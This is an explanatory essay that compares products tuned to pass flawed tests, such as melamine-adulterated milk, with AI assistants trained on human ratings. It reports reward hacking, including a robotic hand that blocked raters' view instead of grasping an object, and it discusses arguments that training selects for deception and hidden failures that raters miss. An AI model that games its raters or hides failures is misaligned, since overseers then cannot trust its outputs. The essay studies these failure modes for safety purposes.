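# Products tuned to pass tests that missed their hazards, and what they teach about training AI on human ratings

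## What a test measures and how it can miss a hazard

In 2008, watered-down milk in China passed its protein tests because someone at the collecting stations had added melamine, a cheap industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) explained that the usual protein tests cannot distinguish protein nitrogen from other nitrogen. China's health ministry linked the milk to 294,000 cases of illness among infants and young children and six deaths.

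A test here means any measurement, trial, inspection or rating used to decide whether to keep selling a product, change it or withdraw it. Examples include a laboratory assay of milk, a clinical trial and a panel of tasters. A hazard is a property of a product that can cause harm, whether or not anyone has identified it. Companies and regulators rely on tests because they cannot wait decades to see how a product affects the people who use it, but some well-known products passed the tests of their day and went on to injure people. Developers of AI assistants now rely on ratings in a similar way, adjusting their models so that people rate the answers highly.

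### How a product comes to fit a test

Tuning means changing a product so that it scores better on a test. The maker doesn't need to know why one version scores better than another. Suppose a biscuit company bakes forty recipes, gives them to a tasting panel, keeps the five the panel likes best, bakes variations on those five and repeats the process. After ten rounds the biscuits will suit the panel very well. If salt improves the taste, they will also be saltier than the first batch, although nobody decided to make the product saltier and perhaps nobody measured the salt.

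How selection affects a property the panel cannot taste depends on how that property relates to flavour. An additive unrelated to flavour may or may not end up in the final recipe, by chance. If the additive tends to accompany good flavour, repeated selection will increase it as surely as if the company had wanted more of it. If it spoils the flavour, selection will remove it, and the panel will have protected the public by accident.

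Choosing the recipe with the highest score also selects partly for luck. Every panel makes errors, and the top recipe out of forty is more likely than the others to have benefited from one, so its score tends to be too high. This effect grows with the number of recipes and with the unreliability of the panel.

A maker can produce a hazardous product that passes a test without intending to deceive anyone. The milk adulterators knew their test's weakness and exploited it deliberately, but a maker who is unaware of a weakness may arrive at the same product by keeping whichever versions score best. Intent matters a great deal for blame, but an inspector who sees only the score cannot detect it.

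### Three ways to miss a hazard

An omitted harm is one that nobody designed the test to look for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may be sold, warns drug companies about such harms in its guidance document *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005). It says that patients do not readily report certain side effects unless someone pays special attention to them. Many antidepressants affect sexual function, for example, and the routine recording of side effects in a trial can underestimate such problems or "entirely miss" them. The agency's remedy is a questionnaire about the specific effect, which works only for effects that somebody already suspects. Other omitted harms come from how people use a product outside the trial. Doctors and pharmacists mix up medicines with similar names, and a trial is unlikely to reveal this because its staff work under controlled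 conditions.

Many tests use an easy measurement as a stand-in for the outcome people care about. The standard laboratory method for protein in milk measures nitrogen and multiplies the result by 6.38, the fixed factor for dairy products. This works well enough for ordinary milk, where most of the nitrogen is in protein. Similarly, early drug trials commonly record what a drug does inside the body, such as changing blood pressure, and leave its effects on illness and death to later, larger trials.

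A stand-in measure fails when it doesn't track the outcome people want. The two may never have been closely related, or tuning a product to the measure may break the relationship. Economists call the second possibility Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a system memorises its practice examples and then does badly on new examples of the same task. When a stand-in fails, the improvement on the measure is real and holds up on new examples, so more testing of the same kind won't reveal that the measure was never quite what people wanted.

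A defeated test is one that a product passes without having the quality the test is meant to show. Melamine, for example, lets milk pass a protein test without adding any protein. A drug that lowers blood pressure without lengthening anyone's life is different, because it does lower blood pressure. Defeating a test usually takes someone who understands its weakness, but it can also happen through blind selection. Lambert mentions language models that learned to repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk in the automatic scoring rewarded the repetition.

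The Chinese milk case combined all three problems. The test measured nitrogen as a stand-in for protein, melamine defeated it, and it did not cover the damage to children's kidneys because nobody runs a protein test to look for poisons. Each problem needs a different fix. A test specific to true protein would have exposed the watered milk, but it would have passed full-strength milk with some other poison in it.

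### What a clean result proves

Suppose that investigators do look for the right harm, with a sound method, and find no cases. The result still leaves room for a harm that is merely uncommon, and a short calculation gives the size of the room. If a harm strikes each person with probability p, the chance that one person escapes it is 1 − p, and the chance that n people all escape it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at the usual 95% level of confidence:

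(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it holds for groups of more than about 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when keyhole surgery was growing rapidly and some surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths or complications.

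If a company gives a new tablet to 1,000 people and none of them suffers liver damage, the true rate of liver damage could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, if a million people went on to take the tablet, 3,000 of them would suffer liver damage. Even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, which would produce one case on average in a trial of this size, more than a third of such trials would find no cases.

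The figure is an upper limit and a poor best guess, because the true rate may well be far lower or zero. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic, and comparisons between treatments can become incoherent if decision makers use the rule for some treatments and another method for the rest.

For drugs taken long term for conditions that are not life-threatening, the FDA's 2005 guidance generally recommended that companies test each one on 1,500 people before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of the 1,500 suffers a particular harm, then by the rule its rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. If the harm takes a full year of use to appear, only the 100 people who took the drug that long can be counted, and if none of them suffers it, the rate could be as high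 as 3 in 100.

The calculation also assumes that any case would stand out. Severe liver injury and bone marrow failure almost never happen spontaneously, so a single well-documented case in a trial is a signal. But some patients with heart disease will die suddenly whatever they take, so investigators can only detect an increase in these deaths by comparing the patients with a control group, a similar set of people who do not get the drug.

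Detection matters as much as the number of people tested. If investigators would notice only one case in ten, a clean result among 1,000 people allows a true rate of up to 1 in 33, ten times higher than if they noticed every case. In general the ceiling is 3/(n × d), where n is the number of people tested and d is the chance that a case is noticed and recorded. If a test omits a harm entirely, d is zero, and a clean result puts no limit on the harm's rate, however many people are tested.

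The rule also doesn't cover people, doses or durations outside the test. Trials have often excluded the very old, patients with several illnesses and patients on other medicines, and many later-stage trials have tested only one dose or a few. A ceiling calculated from healthy forty-year-olds taking one tablet a day for three months does not apply to an eighty-year-old who takes the drug for ten years alongside four others. The FDA accepts that even large trial programmes will not find every risk, and expects some risks to emerge only when tens of thousands or millions of patients use the product. Products therefore need follow-up after release, which means systematically observing their effects in use.

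### How training on human ratings works

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT starts out as a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. At that stage, it continues a question with the kind of text that might follow it on a web page. Developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds like an assistant. They then train it on human ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and training the AI to score well under that model.

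To collect the feedback, developers have the model write two answers to the same question, and a paid rater picks the better one. Raters do this for many questions, without having to write a good answer or explain what makes one good. This is much of the method's appeal, because people often recognise a helpful or well-judged reply that they could not have specified in advance.

The developers then use these choices to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts human ratings by giving each answer a score. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer over the other. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%, and a two-point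 lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

In the last stage, the assistant writes several answers to each of many questions, and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the assistant drifts far from its starting point, because otherwise it can start to produce nonsense that scores well.

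This is close to the biscuit company's procedure, except that after the first tastings an imitation of the panel does most of the tasting. The reward model's score stands in for the raters' judgement, which is formed in a controlled setting and itself stands in for what would serve the people who later use the assistant.

Developers no longer rely only on human ratings to train AI. Where a program can check an answer, as with much mathematics and computer code, they train on the result of the check. Elsewhere, other AI models do much of the rating, often using a written list of principles or a marking scheme for the particular question. This is partly because AI ratings are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. He still expects human ratings to survive. He describes them as noisy but with little systematic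 bias, and AI ratings as consistent but prone to errors in the same direction. For example, some AI judges rate their own answers above those of other models. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models towards the values in a written constitution, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its outside workers.

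Any rating can reflect only what the rater is able to notice. A person who compares two pieces of medical advice on a screen sees how clear and confident they are, and may spot a factual error, but does not see whether a patient followed the advice or how the patient was doing a year later. Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model learns from approval, which leaves a gap between what is good and what people rate as good. They add that training can exploit this gap, as when a robotic hand learned to place itself between the raters and an object instead of reaching for it. Over many rounds of such training, a harm that raters cannot perceive might stay at whatever level chance gave it, or it might rise or fall along with the qualities they reward.

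## The view that tuning to a test hides harm

Some AI safety researchers expect training on ratings to increase the harms that raters cannot perceive. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, made a general case for this in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, engineers build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Wentworth agrees that this usually works, and he thinks humanity would probably survive the arrival of very powerful AI if people could handle it the same way. He worries about problems that people don't see, either because tuning has hidden them or because nobody knew what to look for.

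### Problems that tuning hides

Wentworth imagines a software executive who wants fewer errors, and so pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers respond by making the program fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before. Later they have more, because unseen faults pile up.

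On this account, RLHF works in the same way. It fixes some problems, but those that remain are the ones people tend to miss. One of Wentworth's examples is the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object. This can happen even with a weak model that has no cunning, because people systematically overlook some things and selection favours whatever they overlook. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among proposed methods for making AI safe, because it makes problems less visible.

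A later dialogue between Wentworth and another researcher, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, describes how this could build up. Raters penalise the misleading answers they catch and reward the ones they miss, so each round of training leaves misleading answers that are harder to catch. The other researcher objects that raters also reward good answers, so training must reinforce a mixture of the two. Wentworth replies that small errors in the ratings do little damage. He expects trouble where ratings are wildly wrong about some kinds of outcome, because strong optimisation will push the model towards those outcomes.

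### Questions that nobody asks

Wentworth's other argument doesn't depend on tuning. Suppose someone asks a future AI for a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The design works, they post the plans online, and the world gets clean power. They never thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have said yes, but it had no reason to raise the matter.

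Wentworth argues that having the AI suggest the questions isn't a reliable remedy. He gives the example of a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. If one adviser warns that the powder will explode and another says that the ceremony lets people see distant places, the lord knows too little to tell which is right. He could test the powder, but only by following a procedure he doesn't understand, from an adviser he may have no reason to trust.

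Leaded petrol is the historical example. It made engines run more smoothly, and by Wentworth's account a laboratory trial could not have revealed the damage, which took decades of use on a large scale to appear. (How much the makers already knew is disputed.)

The two arguments imply different remedies. The executive could learn about the silent failures from customers' phone calls, as long as nobody's pay depended on the number of calls. The generator's owner has no second record like this, and asking for a less heavily tuned design would not have helped.

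### Getting what we measure

Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop training on human preferences, had already made a related argument in *What failure looks like* (2019), which Wentworth quotes at length. He expected machine learning to increase people's ability to "get what we can measure". A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. It is harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

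As AI makes people much better at reaching measurable goals, Christiano expects the measures to diverge from what people wanted. A police force might at first reduce complaints by doing its job well, and eventually by suppressing them and hiding its failures. People would notice some of this and improve the measures, but doing so would get harder as the system became more complex, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

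This can happen without the AI doing anything that looks terrible. In the discussion under his post, Christiano wrote that developers could probably train robots not to kill people by having raters judge videos of the predicted results. In his story, the videos still look fine after things have gone badly wrong. He also wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Wentworth is far more pessimistic and puts the probability that trial and error will fail to align human-level AI close to 1.

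### When selection raises an unseen harm

Neither essay contains a mathematical model, but a simple one can put numbers on the effect of selection. Suppose a company has thousands of versions of a product. Each has a quality q and an unseen harm h, which vary independently, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raters give each version a score:

score = q + c·h

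They never perceive the harm, but it may have a side effect they like or dislike, and c is the size of that effect. The company keeps the top 1% of versions.

The top 1% of a bell curve averages 2.665 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of these scores is √(1 + c²). The average harm among the versions kept is therefore:

2.665 × c/√(1 + c²)

| Effect of the harm on the score (c) | Average quality of versions kept | Average harm of versions kept |
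|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.38 | −1.19 |
| 0 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.38 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

As with the biscuit company's additive, selection raises the average harm only when harm raises the score. At c = 0, even very strict selection leaves the average harm unchanged. At c = 1, harm contributes as much as quality to making a version the raters' favourite. If a unit of harm cancels a unit of quality, the favourites are no better on balance than versions picked at random.

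Stricter selection increases the harm. With c at 0.5, the average harm is 0.78 if the company keeps the top 10% and 1.51 if it keeps only the top 0.1%. But quality rises twice as fast as harm in this case, so if the two count equally, the product keeps getting better overall. For further tuning to eventually make the product worse, the model needs another assumption, such as that harm takes extreme values more often than quality does.

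The result also depends on quality and harm being independent. If better versions tend to be somewhat more harmful, with a correlation of 0.3, the average harm among the top 1% is about 0.8 even when c is zero.

### When safety competes for resources

A harm can also help the score indirectly, if preventing it takes time or money that could have gone into something raters notice. Economists studied this problem in employment long before anyone trained a chatbot. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the narrow skills on the tests. (One teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her students the answers.)

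In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a builder is content to work forty hours a week and finds speed no more tiring than careful work. The homeowner can measure speed but not care, and the job is worthless without some care. If the homeowner offers any bonus for speed, however small, the builder earns the most by spending all forty hours on speed. They prove that the homeowner does best to offer a fixed wage. The proof assumes the builder is willing to work without a bonus and to divide the time as the homeowner asks.

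The result can reverse when the tasks help each other. In the general formula for the best bonus on a measured task, the numerator is:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ describes how effort on one task changes the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ describes how quickly the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises. If effort on one task makes the other harder, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, C₁₂ is negative, and a larger bonus is justified because reasoning improves too.

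Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared AI designers to people writing contracts, since both have trouble turning everything they want into rules that guide behaviour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a machine whose objective includes only some of the features of the world that people care about. People want more of every feature, but each one uses up a limited resource. If the machine settles on a state that best meets its objective, it will have driven every omitted feature to its minimum, because any resource used to keep that feature higher could have increased an included one.

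Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the objective. The total value is the sum of the four features. None can fall below zero, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the features start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, it may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, the best possible state, with a total of 20. The objective still rewards going further, so the system ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, with a total of 14.1. Users gain from the tuning at first but end up worse off than before it began.

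Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the losses can grow without limit. Their proof requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one unmentioned feature can fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, Sven Neth points out that the second condition may not hold. In one of Neth's examples, people value happiness and beauty equally, but a machine maximises only happiness. It ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, which slightly raises the total if both started at 2 but lowers it if both started at 3.

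Neth proposes a simpler condition. If some neglected feature is above its minimum today, and no gain elsewhere could make up for driving it to that minimum, optimisation must eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The proof does not show how soon this would happen.

In the model, these losses are avoidable if the machine leaves the unmentioned features untouched, or if a person revises the objective before the machine has moved far. But to revise it well, the person has to know which features currently matter most, and Neth objects that people use incomplete objectives because they cannot measure everything that matters.

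In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the economists' model to AI training. They assume that a model has a fixed budget of effort, and that its behaviour reflects partly the rating system and partly what its designers want. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the rating system covers only one, and the rating system and the designers' aims influence the model equally. The unrated quality then has half the weight of the rated one. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the model devotes 80% of its effort to the rated quality and 20% to the other, when an even split would be best.

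Wang and Huang conclude that this neglect will occur under any training method. But they also assume that effort on one quality, measured or not, never improves another. The idea of a fixed budget fits some harms better than others. Checking a fact takes computation that could have gone into polishing prose, but an honest answer need not take more work than a flattering one. Flattery fits the selection example better, because raters may like it for its own sake.

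### What evidence would count against the view

Wentworth considers the objection that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity has survived. He replies that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology. That may be right, but then past survival is not evidence against his forecast about AI. His claims about ordinary products are easier to check, and he tried to check one.

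*Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* describes a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 stars and only 4 one-star reviews out of 104. The unit blows hot air out of the window through a single hose, and this pulls warm outside air into other parts of the house. The piece argues that a cheap second hose would fix the problem, but that buyers don't notice it. They do notice that a single hose is easy to set up, so the flaw may even help the rating.

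Some readers replied that single-hose units work well enough, so Wentworth ran a test with a cardboard second hose. He predicted beforehand, in *Preregistration*, that it would increase the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors by at least 50%. According to *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, the increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% on high. The room had stayed fairly cool even with the machine off, so he reanalysed the data against that baseline. In the reanalysis, with the fan on high, one hose appeared to cool the room by 1.4°C and two hoses by 2.8°C.

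The doubling agrees with a separate calculation from the exhaust temperatures, but Wentworth chose the analysis that found it after his planned one failed, and it covers only one machine in one room. A commenter added that the machine had cooled the room to about 19°C with a single hose on a hot day, and that shops also sell two-hose models. Buyers may have preferred the cheaper machine. The test is weak evidence that customers overlook serious flaws, and it provides no evidence that tuning products to customer ratings makes flaws worse.

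A stronger test would compare heavily tuned products with less tuned ones, using a measure of harm that played no part in the tuning. It would weaken the claim that tuning hides harm if the heavily tuned products were no more harmful, if versions with higher scores tended to be safer, or if work on the measured qualities usually improved the unmeasured ones. The claim that nobody knew what to look for would be false in any case where someone had identified the hazard before the product went on sale. To judge how common either problem is, researchers would also have to count similarly tuned products that harmed nobody, which a collection of famous disasters leaves out.

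## The views that trial and error works and that the hazards were known

Many people who study technology doubt that tuning hides as much as Wentworth fears. Some think that releasing products, watching what happens and correcting mistakes has made most things safer and can do the same for AI. Others think that somebody usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters, and that the people in charge didn't act.

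### Fixing some problems and hiding others

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, defended the first view in the comments under *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He objected that Wentworth had treated trial and error as either working or failing. Training on human ratings fixes some problems and hides others, and Ngo thought Wentworth had ruled out in advance the possibility that the fixes could decide the outcome.

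Some invented numbers show how both men could be right. Suppose an AI assistant has 100 faults, of which raters can see 80. Training removes 60 of the visible faults and disguises the other 20. The assistant now has only 40 faults, but raters can't see any of them, and the number of invisible faults has doubled. If an invisible fault does k times as much harm as a visible one, perhaps because nobody knows to work around it, the total harm was 80 + 20k before training and is 40k afterwards, so training has made things worse only if k is greater than 4.

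Ngo imagined a scale of how well trial and error works, with a threshold that humanity has to reach to survive. Better training methods move humanity up the scale, though not far enough if the threshold is too high. But he tended to think RLHF would still be useful around the threshold if developers didn't overuse it.

Wentworth replied that companies already have a commercial incentive to make this kind of correction. Customers notice faults in AI products, engineers record bugs, and hired testers look for more. One of the easiest fixes is to collect examples of bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it, so companies will do that whether or not safety researchers help. He argued that if trial and error will be enough, safety research on RLHF adds nothing.

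Ngo answered that some cases lie in between. RLHF might succeed only because researchers had already put a lot of work into it, or it might fail in ways that they discovered early enough to develop something better. Wentworth thought such cases too rare to matter, because people are unlikely to succeed or fail by a small margin. If the difficulty of the problem were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and commerce could deal with anything up to 30, then research that raised the limit to 35 would change the outcome in only 5% of cases. Ngo replied that the most useful work might still be aimed at that 5%, since this kind of effort changes nothing in the other cases. Wentworth doubted this because, if commerce were nearly always enough, he expected the remaining dangers to be ones that trial and error handles badly, and some other method would do more about them.

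They agree that companies will fix the problems customers can see, but disagree about how much of the danger comes from such problems. Another commenter added that trial and error may eventually find a solution, but people may get only a few attempts before an irreversible catastrophe, and the problem keeps changing as AI becomes more capable. Wentworth accepted this. A company that sells a bad tablet can usually withdraw it and try again, although this doesn't help the people the tablet has already injured.

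### Learning from release

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for correction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades while people stay in control, partly because they doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI tools.

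Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. Organisations test a system on unimportant tasks before they trust it with important ones, so a machine that takes instructions too literally would fail long before it could do serious damage. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that training an AI to maximise a single score can go wrong, as when a boat-racing program learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. But they expect such systems to be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

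This argument works well for theft and for boats going in circles, which anyone can recognise as failures. It is weaker for faults that people don't notice. An assistant that flatters its users, or gives them advice that harms them years later, might pass all the early trials and so gain more responsibility.

Real use does expose some failures that tests miss. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program made by Epic, a health software company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, information that isn't available when a hospital needs a prediction. Hospitals found the weakness only after they had begun using the program on patients.

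The essay also offers self-driving cars as evidence that the market can reward caution. Waymo released its cars conservatively and became the leader in safety. Cruise moved faster, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these outcomes. These few examples can't establish a general rule, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it is too early to judge how much Tesla's aggressive approach will hurt the company.

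Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that competition always makes products safer. In American meatpacking, steamboats, mining and clothing factories, companies competed by neglecting safety, because consumers and workers found safety hard to judge and much of the harm fell on other people. Regulation ended this by making companies pay for the harm. Some of the corrections that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on therefore came from laws, whereas Wentworth was describing what companies would do for their own reasons.

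They also treat social media as a case where correction has gone badly. After a car crash, people can often find out whether the car was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. Tracing a teenager's unhappiness to an app is much harder, and researchers still disagree about the effects.

A small increase in a common harm can go undetected for years, even after a product is widely released. Suppose a million people use a product for a year and it gives 1 in 10,000 of them a disease, which makes 100 cases. If the disease is otherwise almost unknown, doctors will soon notice. But if 1% of people get it every year anyway, the 100 cases are added to about 10,000 others, and chance alone typically moves that total up or down by about 100. Even a comparison with a million similar people who didn't use the product probably wouldn't show whether it caused the disease.

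### A laboratory's case for gradual release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes a version of this argument. In a 2025 statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, it said it used to think of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a sudden leap from toy problems to world-changing ones. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

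The statement presented OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as a product of the old way of thinking. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, disputed this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and so was already following the gradual approach. If he is right, OpenAI was being cautious and learning from the release at the same time.

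OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent example, involving a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited use inside the company, staff saw failures that the existing tests had not captured. They paused access, built new tests from what they had learned, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is good evidence for starting small, but the staff could observe these failures, so it doesn't show how the same process would deal with a harm that nobody noticed.

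*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. This matters because people's past success in correcting products is reassuring only if AI resembles those products.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue instead that people often mistake catastrophes such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger for freak accidents, when the hazards were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon". Before the Challenger launch in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that the rockets were more likely to fail in temperatures colder than they were designed for. NASA and its contractor were under pressure to launch and went ahead.

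In another of their examples, a stress test did detect the hazard. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran the test and found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department then changed the assumptions in its model until the test gave a better result, but the hazard remained. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

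The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) makes a similar argument about chemicals and pollution. It followed a 2001 volume of 14 case studies with nine more histories of health hazards, including leaded petrol, mercury poisoning and second-hand tobacco smoke. It concluded that in these cases there was "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action", and that the businesses responsible were slow to respond and sometimes obstructive. Jacqueline McGlade, then the agency's head, wrote in the preface that misplaced certainty that there was no harm had delayed action despite evidence to the contrary.

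The European Environment Agency attributes the delays to companies, but also to badly evaluated information, resistance from established scientists, institutions that prefer the status quo, and the novelty and difficulty of the problems. The first of its twelve lessons is to acknowledge ignorance as well as risk. Its position therefore allows that people may not have understood some hazards.

Hindsight makes early warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 products will cause serious harm. People warn about 18 of these, but they also warn about 98 of the 980 harmless ones. An investigator who studies only the disasters will find that someone gave a warning in nine cases out of ten. But a regulator at the time would have received 116 warnings, of which fewer than one in six were right.

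Even so, if acting on a correct warning prevents the disaster, it is worthwhile for the regulator to act on all 116 warnings as long as preventing one disaster is worth more than about 6.4 times the cost of acting on one warning. The agency also claims that the evidence was good enough to justify action, which is a stronger claim than that somebody once objected. To judge it fairly, historians need to look at the evidence people had at the time and at warnings that turned out to be wrong. The 2013 volume tries to cover the wrong warnings by examining some 80 possible false alarms.

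Some of the examples in *Unsafe at any AUC* don't fit its main claim very well. Kroll and colleagues describe a program that American health organisations used to decide which patients needed extra care. It estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their past care. Much less is spent on Black patients in the United States for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure concealed it. Braver managers would not have solved this problem, because no one had warned them about it.

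### Whether AI needs a new kind of safety thinking

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so different from other technology that people must invent safety for it from scratch. Their title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about cars, and to the "area under the curve", a common measure of how well a model separates two kinds of cases. The car industry had presented safety as a matter of road engineering, driver education and law enforcement, which left out the design of the car. Nader drew attention to the "second collision", in which the people inside a crashing car strike its interior. A better driving test could not have revealed that hazard, and the industry's definition of safety gave it little reason to look for it.

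They see the same habit in AI companies that treat a good score on a benchmark, or standard test, as proof of safety. The score doesn't measure who will use the model or for what, and the harm depends on both. For example, a camera system that identifies people more accurately may make oppressive surveillance more effective.

Their alternative is systems safety, a branch of engineering developed for complex technology such as aircraft. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, then look for conditions anywhere in the system that could lead to them, including among its managers and regulators. The method is useful for finding places where a warning might get lost, or where each part works but the combination is dangerous. It is less help with an omitted harm, because analysts can't list a loss they haven't thought of. Kroll and colleagues also consider it an open question whether the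 leading version of the method suits AI systems, which developers often specify through examples instead of written procedures.

They decline to discuss the risks of hypothetical future AI, which they consider a distraction from existing harms, so they don't answer Wentworth's claim that training selects for whatever raters overlook. A company with excellent managers could still train a model on ratings that have this flaw.

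Narayanan and Kapoor also think that ordinary safety engineering applies to AI, and they recommend devices such as circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. But they have more faith in commercial incentives than Kroll and colleagues, who count those incentives among the causes of disaster. Kroll and colleagues argue that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military aircraft was evidence enough, although it worked differently in the new plane and pilots didn't know about the differences.

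### What each view would change

If tuning hides harm, developers need measures of harm that they don't use for tuning, and they may need to stop tuning earlier. Releasing new versions more often would only give them more of the same ratings.

People who trust trial and error put more weight on correcting mistakes quickly. They favour small releases, good reporting of accidents and quick withdrawal. Narayanan and Kapoor call their approach resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from harms that nobody can predict. They recommend early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that restrictions on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than restrictions on demonstrated ones, especially when less restrictive remedies exist.

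Kapoor and Narayanan also admit in the follow-up that earlier transitions were painful. When computer viruses and worms first spread across the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments have done too little to build resilience against AI risks. This is a serious problem for their position, because quick correction depends on that work.

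If the hazards were already known, better tests may give managers more results to ignore. Kroll and colleagues question the use of a safety test when a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it. They want organisations to decide beforehand which findings will stop a release, so that the engineer who raises a concern doesn't have to win the argument again each time. Large internet companies do something like this to keep their services running. A team has a budget for failures, and once that is used up, new features have to wait. Executives can overrule the delay, but the company's culture makes this hard to do. The arrangement works partly because breakdowns lose the company money. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think regulation or some other outside force has to impose the limit.

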